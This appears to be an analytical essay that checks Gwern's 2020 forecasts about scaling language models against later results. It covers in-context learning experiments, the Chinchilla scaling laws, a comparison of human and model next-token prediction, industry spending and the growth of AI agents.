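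They then traced how Gemma-2, a Google model with 9 billion parameters, did it. At each example the model seems to prepare the ordinary sum, and a group of attention heads detects that the printed answer is different. Other heads carry the difference, "add one", to the new question. With 16 examples the model got 86% of the false sums right. When the researchers replaced the output of just six of these heads with what they produce on ordinary addition, the model got none right and gave the ordinary sum every time. Doing the same to six randomly chosen heads had little effect. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the explanation is incomplete, but it is direct evidence of a model taking a rule from the prompt and applying it to a new case.

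The same model did badly at addition in base 8, which uses only the digits 0 to 7, so that 13+35 makes 50. Base 8 is as orderly as ordinary arithmetic, so a general learner of formal systems should manage it. Ye and colleagues found that after 32 examples, Gemma-2 was right in 93% of the cases where the base-8 answer matches the ordinary one, but in only about 15% of those where a carry made the answers differ. It was apparently still adding in base 10 and trying to correct the result, and the correction is harder to guess because it applies only sometimes.

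So the models pass the first two parts of nostalgebraist's test and fail the last. They can use the examples to make a small change to something they learned in training, which is more than identifying a stored task but less than learning formal systems in general. The result also complicates Gwern's explanation, because this kind of learning doesn't require a model as large as GPT-3. All six models have less than a tenth of its parameters, though they came years later and were trained on far more text.

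Recent theory has been moving towards a similar compromise. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, observe that existing theory mainly explains few-shot learning as identifying a task already present in pretraining. They show mathematically how a model could go further by breaking an unfamiliar task into familiar steps, though the errors from each step add up. The false sums are a very short example, with only an addition and a correction.

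*You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) fits Gwern's argument less well. It studies a much simpler system than a language model, which trains on a fixed set of tasks and then meets a new one. The system would get the best training score by assuming that every prompt is one of the old tasks and never learning anything new. It learns to handle new tasks partway through training, but later it also learns terms that pull its answers towards the nearest old task. So a better training score can go with a worse ability to learn new tasks. Gwern had assumed that the internet contains too many small tasks for a network to store them all, which would prevent this. That is plausible, but nobody has a way to count the tasks.

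*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems by statisticians from May, still described few-shot learning as "poorly understood". It defines "true" in-context learning as success on a task that was not among those in pretraining. Few of the tests in the GPT-3 paper would qualify, though the invented words come close. *CL-bench* (2026) is a demanding modern test of a similar kind. Its tasks require a model to absorb new material from the prompt, such as the law of a fictional country, and then reason with it. The best model in February solved 23.7% of them. This isn't few-shot learning in OpenAI's sense, because the prompts explain the new material instead of giving worked examples, but a model can't answer by recalling newly invented laws.

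Nostalgebraist was more accurate than Gwern about what OpenAI had shown by May 2020. French, trivia and ordinary addition were all in the training text, so the paper couldn't show whether GPT-3 was learning these tasks from the prompt or recognising them from training. Gwern's claim that GPT-3 had learned to learn went beyond that evidence, though later models have made it look much less extravagant. But nostalgebraist was badly wrong to forecast, in the same thread, that people would always prefer fine-tuning to few-shot prompts. Most people who use language models today only write prompts, although developers have already fine-tuned those models to follow instructions.

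## Which of the forecasts came true?

Gwern's forecasts were about models larger than GPT-3, so the argument over what GPT-3 had learned doesn't settle them. As of December 2026, there is enough evidence to judge most of the forecasts. Gwern was largely right about how capable the models would become, but much less reliable on how developers would achieve those capabilities and which companies would try.

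The forecasts about model size, benchmarks and human-level prediction probably come from June 2020, those about Google from late July, and the one about an arms race from the essay's later summary.

### Larger models kept getting better

Gwern expected developers to scale models 100 to 1,000 times beyond GPT-3 and to keep finding new abilities. The period up to 2023 is the cleanest test of this forecast, because developers then improved their models mainly by using more computation for pretraining. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, DeepMind's Gopher 60% and OpenAI's GPT-4 86.4%. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on human feedback, but in its technical report it attributes the exam results mainly to pretraining.

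The forecasts' record since then is more mixed. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right answer rather than for predicting the next piece of text. Other developers soon trained models the same way.

Progress has been fast since then. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and reported in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record 174, five points above the previous best. METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, measures the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In *AI R&D-relevant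 model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this at up to 27 hours for public models, on mostly software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

No laboratory publishes a breakdown of how much of this comes from larger pretraining runs. The most useful comparison involves GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. It was OpenAI's largest model at the time and was not trained to reason at length. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, GPT-4.5 scored 36.7%, against 9.3% for its predecessor GPT-4o. OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored 87.3%. More pretraining still helped a great deal on these problems, but training to reason helped far more. On a multilingual version of MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, GPT-4.5 scored higher than o3-mini.

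Gwern was right that the gains would continue, and in 2020 this was the forecast that mattered most. But scaling up pretraining doesn't account for all of the gains. Gwern had borrowed the AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of learning from raw data to a cake and reinforcement learning to only the cherry on top. By 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was reporting that it had trained its Grok 4 model with reinforcement learning on the same scale as pretraining. Pretraining was still necessary, since systems like Grok 4 all start from a large pretrained model.

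### Trillions of parameters for $10 million to $100 million

This forecast assumed that developers would keep spending most of their extra computation on larger models, as Kaplan and colleagues had recommended. In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that this was a mistake. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and found that parameters and data should grow at the same rate. With ten times the computation, a developer should make the model about three times larger and train it on about three times as much text.

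In practice the new rule meant training on about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two. To test the rule, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as Gopher, but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every task and scored 67.5% on MMLU.

Developers changed course quickly. In the table, the computation is an estimate from the usual rule of six operations per parameter for each token.

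| Model | Developer, year of release | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (GPT-3 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI, 2020 | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1 |
| Gopher | DeepMind, 2021 | 280 billion | 0.3 trillion | 1.6 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind, 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.9 |
| PaLM | Google, 2022 | 540 billion | 0.78 trillion | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta, 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 120 |
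| Kimi K2 | Moonshot, 2025 | 1 trillion (32 billion active) | 15.5 trillion | 9 |

Llama 3.1 is only 2.3 times the size of GPT-3 but took 120 times the computation to train. Gwern stopped expecting parameter counts to keep growing soon after Chinchilla. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, a 2022 review for GPT-3's second anniversary, Gwern predicted that PaLM would be the largest dense model, one that uses all its parameters for every token. Among models whose size is public, that prediction held at least through 2025.

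Kimi K2 does have a trillion parameters. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a small part of the network for each token, so it is cheap to train for its size. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, estimated that the final training run of a similar model, V3, cost $5.6 million. That run used about ten times as much computation as GPT-3's training. At that rate Kimi K2 would have cost about $5 million, which is below Gwern's range. But Gwern had ruled out such models in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, comparing them in a footnote to "a few hundred shallow models glued back-to-back".

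Under the Chinchilla rule, a dense model with a trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, which takes about 380 times GPT-3's computation. Training it would have cost about $1.9 billion at the price Gwern gave for GPT-3, and would still cost about $200 million at DeepSeek's. The leading models have also exceeded the budget. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. The forecast came true only for a kind of model that Gwern had dismissed. Gwern's broader claim, that developers would go 100 to 1,000 times beyond GPT-3, came true for computation but not for model size.

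The Chinchilla results also suggest that Gwern's projected loss of 1.24 was too low. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a formula in which the loss stays above 1.69 nats per token, however much computation is used. Their text and tokens differ from GPT-3's, so only proportional changes in loss are comparable. By their formula, a thousandfold increase in computation lowers the loss by about 11%, compared with 28% on Gwern's curve. If their formula is roughly right, later models gained their abilities from even smaller improvements in prediction than Gwern supposed.

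### WinoGrande

Gwern judged from the graphs in the GPT-3 paper that models would solve many benchmarks like WinoGrande by the time they reached ten trillion parameters. In a typical WinoGrande question, Robert woke up at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, "so he had less time to get ready for school", and the task is to work out who "he" is. Guessing gives 50%, and people score about 94%. GPT-3 got 77.7% with examples in the prompt.

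Google researchers passed the human score on WinoGrande in February 2022 with ST-MoE, a 269-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model that scored 96.1%. But they had fine-tuned it on WinoGrande's training questions, while Gwern was extrapolating from models given only a prompt. With only a prompt, PaLM scored 85.1% and GPT-4 87.5%, well below the human score. Developers then largely stopped reporting the test. The forecast is right if fine-tuning counts, but otherwise the published scores don't settle it, because nobody has announced a dense model with close to ten trillion parameters.

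Within months, Lanrian (2020) made a more careful forecast from the same data in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*. Lanrian plotted the benchmark scores of the eight models in the GPT-3 paper against each model's loss, then extended the trends using Kaplan and colleagues' formulas. Lanrian concluded that near-perfect scores across the benchmarks would take at least 1,000 times more computation, at a cost of about $1 billion, and would more likely than not come after an increase of 100,000 to a million times. Better methods and cheaper hardware would lower the cost. Lanrian would have been somewhat surprised if a hundredfold increase had been enough, and GPT-4's 70-fold increase was not enough on WinoGrande. Gwern's guess gave no such range and didn't define "fall", so it is harder to prove wrong.

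### Matching people at predicting text

Gwern predicted human-level prediction in 2027 by assuming that the computation used in the largest training runs would double every 3.4 months until it reached 2.2 million times GPT-3's. That takes 21 doublings, or six years, so counting from the GPT-3 paper, the date should have been about May 2026 rather than 2027.

Training runs grew more slowly than that. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, about 1,600 times as many as GPT-3, which means a doubling roughly every six months. At that pace the largest runs would reach Gwern's figure in about 2030. The laboratories haven't published how much computation their late-2026 models took, but even a run ten times the size of Grok 4's would be less than a hundredth of Gwern's figure.

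The human-level target was wrong as well. Gwern had found only two human scores to compare with GPT-2's and GPT-3's, and guessed from them that GPT-3 made about twice as much error as a person. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) reject both scores in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. One was a perplexity of 12, which researchers had estimated by asking people to rate how human some sentences sounded, then extending a curve fitted to small, old models far beyond its data. The other was a figure for the LAMBADA test that OpenAI gave without a source.

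Shlegeris and Roger, who worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory in California, measured human performance directly. In their first experiment, 60 people read passages of web text and guessed each next token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3 got 56% on the same passages, and a model with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%, so practice didn't seem to help.

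The second experiment measured people's perplexity, because counting correct guesses doesn't account for confidence. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 possible tokens, so each participant saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one generated by a small version of GPT-2, and said how likely each was. From 1,640 such answers, Shlegeris and colleagues estimated the probability people would have given the real token. People again did worse than small models such as GPT-2 Large, which has under a billion parameters.

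This second result is less secure. It assumes that all participants have the same expectations and play the game optimally, which the researchers call questionable. Sampling error also pushes the estimate down, but that makes people look better than they are. The first experiment's weakness is that people don't think in tokens. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. Five hours of practice is also very little compared with a model's training. Still, Gwern's question was whether a model could match people at the model's own task, and models far smaller than GPT-3 already did.

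This result counts against the essay's claim about understanding. Gwern asked how anyone could deny that a model with a loss below the human 0.7 bits per character "truly understand[s] everything", and added that it could replace people in any writing job. GPT-2 Large could do neither. Its average loss is lower than people's because it estimates the frequencies of names, stock phrases and formatting far more accurately, and those make up most of any text. These gains can outweigh its failures on the few tokens that require reasoning. Gwern had explained at length that those tokens hardly affect the average, which is also why the average is a poor measure of human-level understanding.

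Two parts of the argument haven't been refuted. Gwern also stated a stricter condition, that the model predict as well as a person on every string, and a model that fails on the hard tokens doesn't meet it. Perfect prediction might still require understanding. But we can't use either point to work out which loss to look for.

The same problem came up in a policy dispute in late 2026. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise them only after showing adequate safeguards. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity as the measure. Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 work on scaling laws and was now at Anthropic, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the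 frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that using it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's objection fits the evidence from GPT-4.5 and o3-mini. If training that isn't aimed at predicting text can enormously improve a model's mathematics, a cap on text prediction won't hold the model back. Perplexity may still be useful for comparing pretrained models, but it is an odd measure of distance from human ability, because GPT-2 Large had passed the human level on it in 2019.

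### Google, DeepMind and the arms race

In the July 2020 comment on LessWrong, Gwern called Google Brain and DeepMind "too hidebound" to take up scaling in time. As late as 26 October, Gwern pointed out that no one else had trained a model near the size of GPT-3.

DeepMind trained Gopher, a model larger than GPT-3, for 920 hours in November and December 2020, according to its paper on the model. It didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, so outsiders had no way of knowing about it for a year. In the July comment, Gwern took DeepMind's silence as a lack of interest, even though Gwern's rule of thumb, given in another footnote to the essay, is that the best unpublished work is well ahead of whatever the public can use.

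In a 2022 comment on the LessWrong thread, Gwern conceded that both laboratories had "moved enormously towards scaling since May 2020", DeepMind fairly quickly and Google Brain perhaps more slowly. Gwern added that he hadn't really expected otherwise, which is hard to reconcile with the phrase "too hidebound". His claim in the same comment that Google struggled to turn its research into products was better supported. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google had nothing comparable open to the public until the following spring.

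The forecast that few organisations would change their approach because of GPT-3 proved wrong within about 18 months. By the end of 2021 Huawei, the Korean company Naver, the Israeli start-up AI21, and Microsoft with Nvidia had all announced language models larger than GPT-3. *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* describes such models as "merely entry-stakes".

The arms race, which Gwern had thought even less likely, took longer to start, and ChatGPT did more to set it off than GPT-3 did. In the 2022 review Gwern still expected the largest companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to give the public direct access to their models. A later annotation calls this "the most important wrong prediction" and says that ChatGPT panicked them into competing. In 2023 Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind and put them to work on a rival. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*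 (October 2026) that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a combined total of up to about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it on data centres. That is about 26 times the cost of the Manhattan Project, which Gwern put at about $28 billion in today's money.

Gwern was wrong about both OpenAI's rivals and the race to build larger models. The mistake is strange for someone so confident in scaling, because other companies were bound to notice if larger models kept getting better.

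### A language model at the centre of an agent

In the essay's most ambitious passage, Gwern asked whether GPT-3 would start a race in which people would soon routinely discuss a multimodal model 100 times larger, trained on 100 times as much data, at the centre of an agent that learns and plans across thousands of tasks, such as coding. The bracketed note from October 2025, "Roughly, yes", responds to this question. It contradicts the arms-race forecast in the same page's summary.

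Much of the description fits. The leading models now take images as well as text, and developers train them by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks, of which coding tasks are the most developed. METR's 27-hour figure is for models working as agents, which run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. The amount of data is about right too. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models, released in 2025, on 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

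The forecast was roughly right about what today's systems do, but less accurate about how they work. Gwern imagined a model that reads text in both directions, but today's chatbots still predict from left to right. The agent was to resemble MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns the rules of a game by playing it and then searches through possible moves. Current agents mostly plan by writing out their reasoning in words. There is also no public sign of a dense model 100 times the size of GPT-3.

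The plainer forecast, that large pretrained models would become vital components of other AI systems, did better. Even some robots now use them.

In the 2022 review, Gwern expected a successor to Gato, a DeepMind network trained on about 600 tasks, from video games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. Gwern thought such a model might handle robotics, coding, conversation and office work together. The later annotation marks this forecast "Unknown" because Google dropped the research after ChatGPT to build its Gemini language models. General-purpose agents instead came mostly from language models that developers later taught to use tools.

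These annotations are useful because Gwern admits mistakes in them, but they don't cover every prediction. The review predicted no major progress in self-driving cars over the following two years, and Gwern hasn't annotated this one. By May 2024, when the two years were up, Waymo was giving more than 50,000 paid rides a week in driverless cars.
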